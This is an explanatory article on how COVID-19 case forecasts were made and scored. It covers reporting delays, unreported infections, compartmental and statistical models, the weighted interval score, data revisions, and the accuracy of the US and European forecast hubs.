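# Forecasting COVID-19 case counts: how accurate the models were and how unreported infections affect them

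## What does a forecast of case counts predict?

A COVID-19 case forecast predicts how many infections health authorities will confirm and report in a given place and week. Such forecasts became a routine part of the pandemic response in 2020. In the United States alone, 67 teams submitted almost 15 million of them between July 2020 and December 2021, according to *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024). The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted combined forecasts on its website to support planning.

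The teams used two broad types of model. Compartmental models simulate how the virus passes from person to person, while statistical models extend the pattern in past counts without simulating transmission. Both relied on an official count that left out most infections and recorded the rest late. CDC's *Estimated COVID-19 Burden* (2021) estimated that about one in four US infections was reported up to September 2021.

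### From infection to official count

The incubation period of COVID-19, the time from infection to first symptom, averaged 6.5 days for the original lineage of the virus, 4.9 days for the Alpha variant, 4.6 for Delta and 3.5 for the first Omicron subvariant, according to the pooled estimates in *Assessing changes in incubation period, serial interval, and generation time of SARS-CoV-2*. It varied far more between individuals than between variants. One patient in twenty took more than 16 days to develop symptoms, according to the widest estimate among the early studies reviewed in *The incubation period during the pandemic of COVID-19*.

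Then the person has to decide to get a test, find one and wait for the result. In Belgium in late 2020 and 2021, people with symptoms took a test 2.3 days after onset on average and had a positive result after 2.9 days, according to *Key performance indicators of COVID-19 contact tracing in Belgium*. *One year of laboratory-based COVID-19 surveillance system in Belgium* reports that laboratories passed on more than 95% of results by the following day. Americans waited longer for results, an average of 4.1 days in July 2020, and one test in ten took ten days or more, according to the national survey behind the COVID States Project's *COVID-19 testing* (2020). The time from seeking a test to getting the result averaged 6.2 days that August and September, according to the project's *COVID-19 test result times*, and about 4.6 days in December, according to its *Update on COVID-19 test turnaround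 times*.

Jahja, Chin and Tibshirani (2021), in *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections*, measured the delay from first symptom to official report in US patient records. The delay was typically 5 to 10 days but sometimes 30 or more, with a median of 8 days in mid-November 2020. Adding the incubation period of the original lineage gives roughly two weeks between infection and report.

Two weeks is long enough for about two generations of infection. The generation interval, the time between a person becoming infected and infecting someone else, averaged 7.1 days for Alpha and 6.5 for Delta in an Italian province, according to *Estimation of the incubation period and generation time of SARS-CoV-2*. About half of transmission there happened before the infecting person had symptoms. By the time an American case was counted, the people that patient had infected were often infecting others.

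Jahja and colleagues express the delay as an equation. Let x be the number of people who develop symptoms on a given day and whose infections will eventually appear in the count, and let p(k) be the probability that the report comes k days after the first symptom. The expected number of reports on day t is then

reports(t) = p(1)·x(t−1) + p(2)·x(t−2) + … + p(45)·x(t−45)

where 45 days is the longest delay they allow. Each day's count is a blend of many earlier days, so a sharp turn in infections shows up late and blurred. Suppose infections double every week and every report arrives exactly 14 days after infection. Today's count then reflects an epidemic a quarter of its present size, before anyone allows for infections that go unreported. Working backwards from reports to infections is possible, but it is least reliable for the most recent days, because most of the reports that would reveal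 those infections have yet to arrive.

### Where infections drop out

The equation covers only infections that someone eventually reports. Desta, Ota and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario*, estimated how many infected people go uncounted at each step before reporting. They studied the period up to 23 May 2020, when testing there was limited to people who met criteria such as recent travel, severe illness or work in health care. The right-hand column below applies their average share for each step, in sequence, to 1,000 infections.

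| Step | Share who pass it | Left of 1,000 infections |
|---|---|---|
| Develops symptoms | 83% | 834 |
| Meets the testing criteria | 43% | 362 |
| Seeks care | 37% | 132 |
| Gets a test | 70% | 92 |
| Test detects the virus | 79% | 73 |
| Enters the health department's count | 80% | 58 |

Case counts miss infections mainly because many people are never tested. More than half of the people with symptoms did not qualify for a test, and nearly two thirds of those who qualified did not seek care.

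Some of these shares are much more certain than others. In the city's online survey, only about 17% to 23% of people who had sought care said they got a test. Desta and colleagues thought this was too low, so they used it as a minimum and took 75%, a figure from the 2009 influenza pandemic, as the most likely value. That choice accounts for most of the uncertainty in their total. If 20% of people who sought care got a test, rather than 70%, about 17 infections in 1,000 would be counted instead of 58. The last step probably loses fewer people than the table shows, because its 5,530 reported cases include only people with symptoms, while the 6,929 positive tests used as the denominator also include people without symptoms.

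Toronto's rules were strict, but even where the official advice was to get a test, many people did not. *Adherence to the test, trace, and isolate system in the UK* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2021) analysed surveys from March 2020 to January 2021. Of respondents with a recent cough, fever or loss of smell or taste, 18% said they had requested a test. Only about half of all respondents could name those main symptoms. Many of the people with a cough may have had another illness, so 18% is not an ascertainment rate, which is the share of all infections that become reported cases. The low figure does show that the count depended on whether people chose to seek a test.

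Infections go uncounted more often because people aren't tested than because tests give wrong results. CDC assumes that the standard laboratory test detects 79% to 98% of infections. For the United States up to mid-April 2020, beSpacific's *CDC COVID-19 Science Update released September 22, 2020* attributes 84% of the gap between estimated infections and confirmed cases to incomplete testing and 16% to inaccurate tests.

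Some unreported infections cause symptoms, while others are asymptomatic, meaning they never do. Of the 942 infections that drop out of the Toronto table, 776 are symptomatic and 166 are asymptomatic. Asymptomatic infections can also enter the count, for instance when a health department tests the contacts of a known patient. In the Toronto data used for the table's first share, 1,610 of 9,701 confirmed cases were not recorded as symptomatic.

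The asymptomatic share is hard to measure because a person without symptoms on the day of the test may be presymptomatic and fall ill later. Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections*, reviewed studies that followed people long enough to tell the difference. Across 46 investigations of contacts and outbreaks, the summary estimate of the asymptomatic share was 19%, but results varied so widely that a new study of this kind could plausibly find anything from 2% to 70%. Asymptomatic people infected about a third as large a share of their contacts as people with symptoms did. Some unreported infections do have symptoms, so a model that treats them all as asymptomatic will probably understate how much they spread the virus.

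### How a compartmental model works

The simplest compartmental model, called SIR, divides the population into a susceptible share s, an infectious share i and a recovered share r. *The mathematics of multiple lockdowns* gives its equations as

ds/dt = −βsi

di/dt = βsi − γi

dr/dt = γi

Each line gives the rate at which one share changes. New infections occur at the rate βsi, because each one needs a susceptible person and an infectious person to meet. The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible. Infectious people recover at the rate γ, so they stay infectious for 1/γ days on average.

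People who catch the virus cannot pass it on at once. The SEIR model therefore adds an exposed share e, for people who have caught the virus but are not yet infectious:

ds/dt = −βsi

de/dt = βsi − μe

di/dt = μe − γi

dr/dt = γi

The average stay in the exposed state, 1/μ days, is the latent period. It ends when a person becomes infectious, whereas the incubation period ends when symptoms begin. Much COVID-19 transmission happens before symptoms, so the latent period is often the shorter of the two.

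In both models, the basic reproduction number, R₀, equals β/γ, which is the number of infections a person causes per day multiplied by the average number of days they are infectious. It is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. As people become infected, s falls and the reproduction number drops to R₀ × s. Once it is below 1, each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average, and the epidemic shrinks. If R₀ is 2, that happens when half the population has been infected.

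The growth rate, written λ here, is the proportional change in new infections per day. Infections that double every seven days have a growth rate of ln 2 / 7, or about 10% a day. A forecaster can estimate λ directly from a series of counts. Getting from there to a reproduction number takes an assumption about the generation interval, as *Inferring generation-interval distributions from contact-tracing data* explains, and the answer changes with the assumption. If every generation interval lasts exactly T days, then R₀ = e^(λT), the formula in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a paper on two mosquito-borne viruses. For the SEIR model, *Transmissibility of COVID-19 in 11 major cities in China* gives

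R₀ = (1 + λ × latent period) × (1 + λ × infectious period)

With the seven-day doubling time and a total of seven days for T, the first formula gives a reproduction number of 2.0. The second gives 1.8 if the week splits evenly between the latent and infectious periods, and 1.7 if there is no latent period. The same case curve is compatible with all three values. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* notes that, in general, estimating a growth rate doesn't require such mechanistic assumptions.

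These equations have no terms for testing or reporting. The infectious share includes everyone who can pass on the virus, and *The basic reproduction number of COVID-19 across Africa* explicitly includes both symptomatic and asymptomatic people in its infectious compartment. To forecast reported cases, a modeller must also multiply new infections by an ascertainment rate and spread the result over later days, using delay probabilities like those of Jahja and colleagues.

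### How a statistical model extends the series

A statistical model can skip all of this, because it predicts reported cases directly from past reported cases. If a state reports 1,000 cases one week, 1,200 the next and 1,440 the week after, each count is 1.2 times the last, so the simplest extrapolation multiplies 1,440 by 1.2 and predicts 1,728. Other statistical models compute next week's count as a weighted sum of several recent weeks' counts, or fit a curve of a chosen shape to past counts.

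One such curve is the logistic, which *A hybrid approach to forecast the COVID-19 epidemic trend* writes for the cumulative total P at time t as

P(t) = K·P₀·e^(rt) / [K + P₀·(e^(rt) − 1)]

Here P₀ is the starting total, r is the early growth rate (not the recovered share) and K is the ceiling at which the total levels off. The curve rises almost exponentially at first, then bends and flattens. When a forecaster fits it to official counts, K is a ceiling on reported cases, estimated from the shape of the curve so far and not from the number of people still susceptible. The formula describes only one wave, so a second wave after the curve has flattened requires a new fit.

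### Forecasts, projections and forecast hubs

A forecast is a prediction of what will be observed, with its uncertainty, whereas a projection is an estimate of what would follow if certain assumptions held. "If contacts fall by half next month, weekly cases will drop below 5,000" is a projection, and it is not wrong merely because contacts never fell and cases stayed high. A forecast can be wrong for that reason, because it must include an assumption about what people and governments will do, even if the assumption is that nothing will change. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 26 models, and only three included an assumption that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the weeks ahead.

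A forecast's horizon is how far ahead it extends, which is one to four weeks in most published evaluations. Cases are reported about two weeks after infection, so most of those reported in the first week of a forecast come from infections that had already happened when it was made. Most of those reported in the fourth week come from later infections, whose number depends on behaviour and policy in the meantime.

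Early in the pandemic, teams published their forecasts in different formats, which made them hard to compare. A forecast hub solves this by collecting forecasts from many teams in one format before the outcome is known. Climate scientists pioneered this approach, and epidemiologists had adapted it to dengue and influenza before the pandemic (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023, *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*). The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and added forecasts of cases that July, for the nation, the states and all 3,143 counties. The European hub opened in March 2021 and covered 32 countries.

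The US hub asked teams for seven quantiles for each place and week. These are values that the eventual count should fall below with a stated probability: 2.5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 97.5%. The 50% quantile is the team's central estimate. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles enclose a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the eventual count 95 times in 100. Scoring rules measure a forecast's error by comparing its quantiles with the eventual count.

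A common format also makes it easy to combine forecasts into an ensemble. Over the period that Lopez and colleagues studied, the US hub took the median of all submissions at each quantile. The European hub began with the mean and switched to the median in July 2021, after a few anomalous submissions had made the combined uncertainty extremely wide. If three teams predict 10,000, 12,000 and 50,000 cases, the mean is 24,000 and the median is 12,000.

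### Reported cases and the epidemic behind them

Both hubs checked forecasts against counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University. For the United States, the university's researchers gathered running totals from the websites of local health departments, and a week's cases were the total on one Saturday minus the total on the Saturday before. Each case therefore counted towards the week it was published, even if the person had been infected two weeks earlier or the report had taken a month. States also defined a case differently and changed their definitions over time, and home tests changed who was counted.

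A forecaster can therefore predict infections correctly and still get the case count wrong. Suppose a region has 100,000 new infections every week, and its ascertainment rate rises from 20% to 30% because new test sites open. Weekly reported cases rise from 20,000 to 30,000 with no change in transmission. A compartmental model that correctly held infections steady would miss the rise unless the modeler had foreseen the new sites, while a statistical model that picked up the trend in reporting might score well. The problem is milder when the ascertainment rate changes slowly, because cases and infections then grow at nearly the same pace. Jahja and colleagues point out that estimates of the reproduction number remain approximately right in that case.

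Even when the trend is right, the number of infections matters, because people with unreported infections also spread the virus and then become immune, at least for a time. If reported cases add up to 10% of the population, one infection in four is reported, and nobody has been infected twice, then 40% of people have been infected and 60% are still susceptible. A model that treats the official count as complete would start with 90% susceptible.

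## How is a forecast scored?

The simplest score for a forecast is its absolute error, the difference between the central estimate and the count that health authorities later report. If a team's median estimate is 1,000 cases and the reported count is 1,300, the absolute error is 300. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over many places and weeks.

Absolute error doesn't account for the uncertainty a team states. Two forecasts with a median of 1,000 cases have the same error even if one has a 95% prediction interval of 950 to 1,050 and the other has an interval of 500 to 1,500. A count of 1,300 would be very unlikely under the first forecast but plausible under the second.

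Coverage is a check on that uncertainty. It is the share of prediction intervals that contained the later count, so 95% intervals should have a coverage of about 95%. If 150 of a team's 200 intervals contain the count, coverage is 75% and the team was overconfident. Coverage well above 95% means the intervals were wider than they needed to be. However, coverage does not measure how wide an interval is or how far outside it the count falls. A forecaster could reach exactly 95% by giving a range from zero to the whole population 19 times out of 20, and a range that could not contain the count the other time.

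### The weighted interval score

The weighted interval score (WIS) combines the error and the stated uncertainty in one number, and lower is better. The forecast hubs used the version set out by Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. It starts with a score for each prediction interval. Let l and u be the interval's lower and upper ends, and let α be the probability that the forecast leaves outside it, which is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Then

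interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the count to the interval)

where the distance is zero if the count falls inside. For a forecast with median m and K intervals, and a later count y,

WIS = [½ × |y − m| + sum of (α/2 × interval score)] / (K + ½)

The factors 2/α and α/2 cancel in the penalty for misses, so each case by which the count falls outside any interval adds 1 to the sum in the square brackets. Each case of interval width adds only α/2, which is 0.25 for a 50% interval and 0.025 for a 95% interval.

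Suppose the case count is 1,300. Forecast A has a median of 1,000, a 50% interval of 900 to 1,100 and a 95% interval of 700 to 1,250. Forecast B has the same median but wider intervals, with a 50% interval of 800 to 1,200 and a 95% interval of 500 to 1,500.

| Part of the score | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the absolute error | 150 | 150 |
| Width of 50% interval × 0.25 | 50 | 100 |
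| Distance outside 50% interval | 200 | 100 |
| Width of 95% interval × 0.025 | 13.75 | 25 |
| Distance outside 95% interval | 50 | 0 |
| Sum | 463.75 | 375 |
| WIS (sum ÷ 2.5) | 185.5 | 150 |

B has the better score, although its central estimate is no closer to the actual count. Its wider intervals add to its penalty for width but reduce its penalty for misses by a larger amount. A's narrower intervals would have scored better if the count had fallen between about 839 and 1,161.

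The weights also give forecasters a reason to state what they believe. Suppose a team considers raising the upper end of its 95% interval by one case. This always adds 0.025 to the sum, but it also subtracts 1 if the count lies above the interval. The change is worthwhile only if the team thinks the chance of such a high count is more than 2.5%. The team should therefore expect its best score from setting the upper end at the value it thinks the count has a 2.5% chance of exceeding, which is the quantile that the hubs requested. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting something other than their true beliefs.

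Earlier US influenza forecasting contests used a different measure, the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. A handful of quantiles isn't enough to calculate that probability, especially when the count falls outside the widest interval. Such counts are common, since even perfectly calibrated 98% intervals would miss the count in about one US state a week.

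The logarithmic score and the WIS can also disagree. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast averaging 60 with a narrower one averaging 80, when the outcome is 190. The logarithmic score favours the forecast of 60, because its wider spread gave 190 slightly more probability. The WIS, where lower is better, favours the forecast of 80, by 87.8 to 103.9, because it was closer. Bracher and colleagues argue that the forecast of 80 would have been more useful to someone planning hospital beds, but accept that the logarithmic score may be preferable where a single badly wrong forecast is very damaging.

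Coverage and the WIS can also rank models differently. In the 2016–17 US influenza season, one model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the observations and another's contained all of them. The first model's coverage was closer to 80%, but its average WIS was worse, at 0.35 percentage points against 0.25. Its intervals were about as wide as the other model's, and it received larger penalties for observations that fell outside them.

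If a forecast gives only a central estimate, its weighted interval score (WIS) equals its absolute error. Both are measured in cases, so *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* could compare teams that gave no intervals with teams that did.

Scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same formula. An earlier draft by Bracher and colleagues gave the median more weight, which would give A a score of 204.6 and B a score of 175. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) sum over the quantiles instead of averaging, which would give 927.5 and 750. B has the better score under all three formulas.

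### The baseline and relative WIS

A WIS of 150 cases is excellent for a large state in a surge but poor for a small state in a quiet month. Evaluators therefore compare a model's WIS with that of a baseline, a deliberately simple forecast. The hubs' baseline uses the latest weekly count as its median forecast for each of the next four weeks and bases its uncertainty on past week-to-week changes. A model that cannot beat the baseline is of little use to anyone who already knows the latest count and how much counts usually change.

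Relative WIS is a model's WIS divided by the baseline's. If the baseline had scored 200 in the example above, A's relative WIS would be 0.93 and B's would be 0.75, which means B would have 25% less error than the baseline. A value above 1 means the baseline did better.

Teams are harder to compare when some skip weeks. Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) explain in *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance* that scores tend to be lower when there are few cases, so a team that forecasts mainly in quiet periods gets a misleadingly good average. Suppose a team forecasts only in summer and averages a WIS of 20, while the baseline averages 15 in those weeks and 100 over the whole year. The team did a third worse than the baseline in the same weeks, but dividing its score by the baseline's full-year average gives a ratio of 0.2, which wrongly suggests that it did much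 better.

*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) adjusts for this by comparing models in pairs, and Lopez and colleagues do the same for cases. For each pair, they divide one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the forecasts that both teams made. They then take the geometric mean of each model's ratios, an average in which ratios of 2 and ½ cancel out. A model's relative WIS is its geometric mean divided by the baseline's.

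The result still depends on the baseline. *Mind the Baseline* compares ten ways of building one, using data from COVID-19 and influenza hubs. For influenza, the share of models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93% depending on the choice, and no baseline met all of the paper's criteria for a good one. Lopez and colleagues found that the hubs' baseline, which predicts a flat line, beat most teams when cases were rising or falling, but only because its intervals were wider. A model with a relative WIS below 1 therefore beat the baseline used, but might not beat a different one.

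### Large waves and the logarithmic scale

The WIS is measured in cases, so it grows with the epidemic. If every number in the example were ten times larger, A would score 1,855 and B 1,500, although their proportional errors would be the same. Suppose a state has 40 quiet weeks with 1,300 cases each and 12 wave weeks with 13,000 each, and a team's proportional errors match B's every week. The 12 wave weeks then contribute 75% of the team's total score for the year. Large places dominate average scores in the same way, which is why Cramer and colleagues left the national forecasts out of their averages across states.

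Bracher and colleagues defend this weighting because they think predicting 200 deaths when 400 occur should count for more than predicting 2 when 4 occur. They also warn against using percentage errors instead, because these give forecasters an incentive to report something other than their median or mean.

*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) argues for taking the natural logarithm of both the forecast and the count before computing the WIS. On this scale, an error depends on the ratio between forecast and count. A forecast of 1,000 for a count of 1,300 has an error of ln(1,300/1,000) = 0.26, and so does a forecast of 10,000 for a count of 13,000. Forecasts A and B score 0.161 and 0.136, and these scores would stay the same if the forecasts and the count were all ten times larger.

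The logarithmic error is also an error in the growth rate. If a team starts from an accurate current count and forecasts t days ahead,

logarithmic error = t × |forecast growth rate − actual growth rate|

where each growth rate is the average over those t days. An error of 0.26 at two weeks means that the team's growth rate was off by about 1.9 percentage points a day.

Scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale changes which errors matter most. Suppose cases double from 1,000 to 2,000 in two weeks. A team that expected no growth forecasts 1,000 and misses by 1,000 cases. A team that overestimated the growth rate by the same amount forecasts 4,000 and misses by 2,000. The overestimate is twice as large an error on the ordinary scale, but the two errors are equal on the logarithmic scale.

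In the European hub's two-week forecasts for Germany, the ordinary scale heavily penalized models for predicting further growth after a peak, but penalized them little for missing an upswing from low numbers, as in July 2021. The logarithmic scale gave the missed upswing more weight. It also changed the models' average rankings across the hub, although their rankings for any single place and week usually stayed much the same.

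Zero has no logarithm, so Bosse and colleagues add 1 to every forecast and every observed count before taking logarithms. Adding 0.001 instead gives the smallest countries the most weight, and adding a very large number almost restores the ordinary scale. Forecast intervals that reach down to zero also become extremely wide in relative terms, which worsened the score of the European hub's baseline.

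Taking the logarithm of the weighted interval score (WIS), rather than of the forecasts and case counts before scoring, makes the score improper. In a simulation, forecasters could expect the best score by understating the correct spread by about 10%.

Bosse and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well as the ordinary one. The ordinary scale suits a reader who cares how many cases a forecast was off by, but the logarithmic scale is more informative for someone who needs early warning of a rise.

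### Revised counts and the advantage of hindsight

All of these scores need a final count, but published counts change. Laboratories send some results late, health departments correct errors, and states change their definition of a case. A department that clears a backlog may publish thousands of old cases in one day. When this happened, researchers at Johns Hopkins tried to work out with local officials which earlier dates the cases belonged to. The published case rate around Charlotte, North Carolina, showed a spike in October 2020 until a major correction on 19 October lowered it and changed all the earlier figures.

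Lopez and colleagues compared the counts as first published with those on record in April 2022. For the 50 states and the District of Columbia, they found a revision in 721 of 4,241 weekly counts, or 17%. Their main findings were essentially the same without those weeks. They also left out two weeks with negative counts, which can arise when a correction lowers the running total. One was in Missouri and the other in the US Virgin Islands.

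Scoring an old forecast against a revised count is reasonable, since that is the best estimate of what happened. But when researchers test a new model on past data and use the revised counts as input, the model has information that forecasters didn't have at the time. Suppose a state reports 3,000 cases one week and 5,000 the next, and officials later discover that 2,000 of the 5,000 were a backlog from months before. Teams forecasting at the time saw a steep rise and may have predicted that it would continue. A model tested a year later is given 3,000 for both weeks, predicts another 3,000 and looks far more skilful.

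McDonald and colleagues measured the effect by running the same forecasting experiments twice for 306 US hospital regions in the second half of 2020, once with only the data available on each forecast date and once with the final data. Using final data made the results look up to 10% better and changed the ranking of the models. Two sources of insurance claims data performed about equally well in the final-data run, but one was clearly better in real time because its early figures needed less revision.

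The advantage of using revised data grows with the size of the revision. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed a retrospective test of hospitalisation forecasts from an AI system. A later version of the system led real-time rankings. Against an ensemble that had forecast in real time, the tested system's WIS ratio was 1.00 where the most recent figure was later revised by at most 1%, and 0.69 where it was revised by more than a quarter.

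A fair retrospective test needs a record of what forecasters could have known on each date. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes a database that stores every figure with the date of the events and the date of publication, so that researchers can rebuild the data as they stood on a given day. Tang, Rumack and colleagues (2025) take another approach in *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*, using past revisions to estimate the final value of a provisional figure.

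Some researchers use final data on purpose. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* does so to estimate how much case counts could help to forecast hospitalisations if reporting were perfect. Forecasts submitted to a hub avoid the problem of using later data, because the teams had only the data available at the time.

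## How accurate were forecasts one to four weeks ahead?

The best forecasts of COVID-19 cases were fairly reliable one week ahead, but by the third or fourth week they were often little better than assuming that nothing would change. They were least accurate when cases were rising fast, which is when they would have been most useful. Forecasts of deaths remained much more accurate over the same four weeks.

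### The US evaluation

Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts, about 65% of those that teams sent to the US hub between 28 July 2020 and 21 December 2021. To qualify, a team had to give all seven quantiles for each of the next four weeks and take part in at least half the weeks. It also had to cover at least 50 states and territories for the state comparison, or at least 75% of counties for the county comparison. That left 22 sets of forecasts for the nation, 23 for states and 15 for counties, including the hub's own models.

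Counties account for 97% of the 9.7 million forecasts. The total overstates the amount of evidence, because case counts in different places rise and fall together. An unexpected change in cases in one week makes thousands of forecasts inaccurate at once, and the period contains only a few large waves.

For states and territories, seven of 22 models had a lower average error than the baseline, as measured by relative WIS. Nationally, 11 models did, or about half. Six models, including the hub's own ensemble, beat the baseline at both levels. These counts do not support the statement in Lopez and colleagues' abstract that "most COVID-19 case forecasts outperformed a naïve baseline model". In their discussion, they write instead that few teams beat it, which fits the state results.

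A separate regression that adjusted for forecast horizon and the number of cases gave a similar split. Six teams and the ensemble did better than the baseline, and eight teams did worse.

Most teams were also overconfident. In the worst set of forecasts, the 95% intervals contained the later count only 23% of the time, and only one model, LNQ-ens1, reached 90% for the nation, the states and the counties alike. No team's 50% intervals contained the later count more than 36% of the time.

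LNQ-ens1, which combined three machine-learning models, was the best model on most measures. However, its forecasts were available for only about two thirds of the period and ended in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Unlike relative WIS, coverage is not adjusted for missing forecasts, so the model's good coverage doesn't show whether its intervals would have been as reliable during the Delta and Omicron waves.

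### States and counties

Most models did better against the baseline in larger places. Their relative WIS was lower for the nation than for the states, and lower for large counties than for small ones. For example, a model from Los Alamos National Laboratory did better than the baseline for the nation and the states but worse in smaller counties. Models from three teams showed the opposite pattern, and the hub's ensemble did about equally well at every level.

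Lopez and colleagues think chance explains much of the difference. The smallest fifth of US counties have fewer than about 8,900 people each. If such a county usually reports ten cases a week, an outbreak in one nursing home could triple its count, and a forecaster could not have predicted it. In a state with millions of people, many such outbreaks occur every week, so the total changes more smoothly.

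Only LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble were at least as accurate as the baseline in every state and territory. The baseline beat more models in Colorado, Kansas and Puerto Rico than in Mississippi, South Carolina and West Virginia, but accuracy varied more by model than by place.

### One week ahead and four weeks ahead

On every measure that Lopez and colleagues used, forecasts were worse at four weeks than at one. Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021), who include the leaders of the US hub, report on the hub's state-level ensemble forecasts up to September 2021. One week ahead, the 95% intervals for cases, hospitalizations and deaths each contained between 89% and 92% of the later observations. At three and four weeks, the intervals for cases contained less than 80%.

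Averaged over all weeks, the ensemble's case forecasts beat the baseline at every horizon, although by less at the longer ones. But the ensemble did worse than the baseline in several weeks, especially during the Delta wave and at longer horizons. Reich and colleagues warn that forecasts three and four weeks ahead could look accurate for many months and then perform badly for weeks in a row.

### Rises, peaks and falls

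To find out when forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks into four phases using estimates of the reproduction number. A week was "increasing" if the reproduction number was at least 90% likely to be above 1, and "decreasing" if it was at least 90% likely to be below 1. They called the weeks between an increase and a decrease a peak, and the weeks between a decrease and an increase a nadir.

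Most models did worst when cases were rising and next worst when they were falling. They did better at peaks and, judged by coverage, best at nadirs. Lopez and colleagues compared the models' scores in each phase with the baseline's average score over all phases, so part of this pattern reflects how hard the rising weeks were to forecast by any method, including the baseline. LNQ-ens1 and the hub's ensemble scored better than that average in all four phases.

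Teams generally predicted too few cases while cases were rising and too many while cases were falling. Most predicted too few at the peak, although several predicted too many.

Lopez and colleagues also checked whether teams had at least predicted the direction of change. They counted a forecast as predicting an increase if its whole 50% interval lay above the latest count, meaning the team saw at least a 75% chance of a rise. Only a minority of forecasts for weeks when cases were rising predicted an increase. Teams predicted increases more often for peak weeks, when growth had already stopped. Similarly, they often still predicted a decline at the nadir. Overall, the most common forecast was no clear change.

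When cases were rising in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the share of 95% prediction intervals that contained the reported count fell below 50%, even for forecasts one week ahead. In November 2020, the ensemble's one-week-ahead intervals missed the count in more than half of the states and territories.

The ensemble's national intervals contained the case count one week ahead in January 2021 and December 2021, but not two, three or four weeks ahead. The ensemble missed a large fall in cases in January and a large rise in December.

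### CDC withdraws the case forecasts

CDC began posting the hub's case forecasts on 6 August 2020. On its *COVID-19 Forecasts* web page for 25 November 2020, the agency gave a range of 1.1 million to 2.5 million new cases for the week ending 19 December. It cautioned that such intervals might still be too narrow, because more counts than expected had fallen outside them in recent weeks.

On 6 September 2021 the hub removed case forecasts three and four weeks ahead from its official ensemble, and three weeks later it removed those two weeks ahead. Reich and colleagues had set no criterion in advance, but after looking at the results they settled on an informal rule. Forecasts were fit to publish only if their 95% intervals had never contained fewer than half of the reported counts for more than three weeks in a row. Nearly all of the forecasts they suspended had failed this test.

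The rule is based on runs of bad weeks because a single bad week proves little. An unexpected event that pushes up cases across the country will lower coverage in most states at once, even for a good model. Repeated failures in several separate waves are much harder to attribute to bad luck. A rule chosen after seeing the data could have been picked to fit the conclusion, but this one was lenient, since a forecast could pass with coverage far below 95%.

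The hub kept producing the longer forecasts for research, while CDC published case forecasts until December 2021, according to Lopez and colleagues. The last set CDC published came out as Omicron was spreading and had the worst WIS of the period for the nation, the states and the counties. In most places, the reported count fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

The reason, according to a notice dated 26 January in the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services' *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022), was that recent case forecasts had shown "low reliability" at all four horizons. CDC would not summarize them again until it saw a sustained improvement. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* says the case forecasts ended in February 2022, not December 2021. February may be when CDC formally ended them, since the January notice had already replaced the usual summary.

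CDC continued to publish death forecasts until March 2023. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub continued to combine case forecasts until February 2023, so for about a year it produced a case forecast that CDC did not publish.

### The European hub

Sherratt and colleagues compared forecasts from 29 models with the hub's ensemble for 32 European countries from 8 March 2021 to 7 March 2022, a year that included both Delta and Omicron. The individual models had a median relative WIS of 1.04 for cases and deaths together, so the typical model did slightly worse than the baseline. The ensemble's median was 0.71, and for cases it scored better than the individual models 83% of the time.

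Its advantage depended heavily on the horizon.

| Median relative WIS of the European ensemble | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| Deaths | 0.69 | 0.76 |

One week ahead, the ensemble's case forecasts had 38% less error than the baseline's, a slightly larger advantage than it had for deaths. Four weeks ahead, the advantage for cases had shrunk to 10%. These figures are medians across countries, so the advantage was smaller in half of the countries.

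The ensemble's prediction intervals for cases also became less reliable at longer horizons. One week ahead, the 50% and 95% intervals contained about 50% and 95% of the counts, as they should, but the shares fell further short with each additional week. For deaths, the 95% intervals contained about 95% of the counts at all four horizons.

The European ensemble's one-week intervals were therefore somewhat better calibrated than the American ensemble's. The choice of weeks may explain part of the difference. Sherratt and colleagues excluded any week whose count was later revised by more than 5%, and the week after it, whereas Lopez and colleagues kept revised weeks in their main analysis. Excluding these weeks is fair to forecasters, who could not have known that the figures were wrong, but people relied on the forecasts in those weeks too.

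Sherratt and colleagues concluded that users should put more weight on forecasts of deaths than on forecasts of cases beyond two weeks.

### Germany and Poland

A smaller hub for Germany and Poland provides a stricter test because its organizers registered their evaluation plan on 8 October 2020, before the first forecasts came in. They therefore could not choose measures or dates to suit the results. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covers October to December 2020, when 13 teams took part. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022) covers 15 models from January to April 2021.

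The teams disagreed widely in the first period. On 19 October 2020, some expected German cases to return to the lower levels of previous weeks by mid-November, while others expected exponential growth. On almost every forecast date, two models had 95% intervals that barely overlapped, if at all, so at least one of the two intervals was almost certain to miss the actual count.

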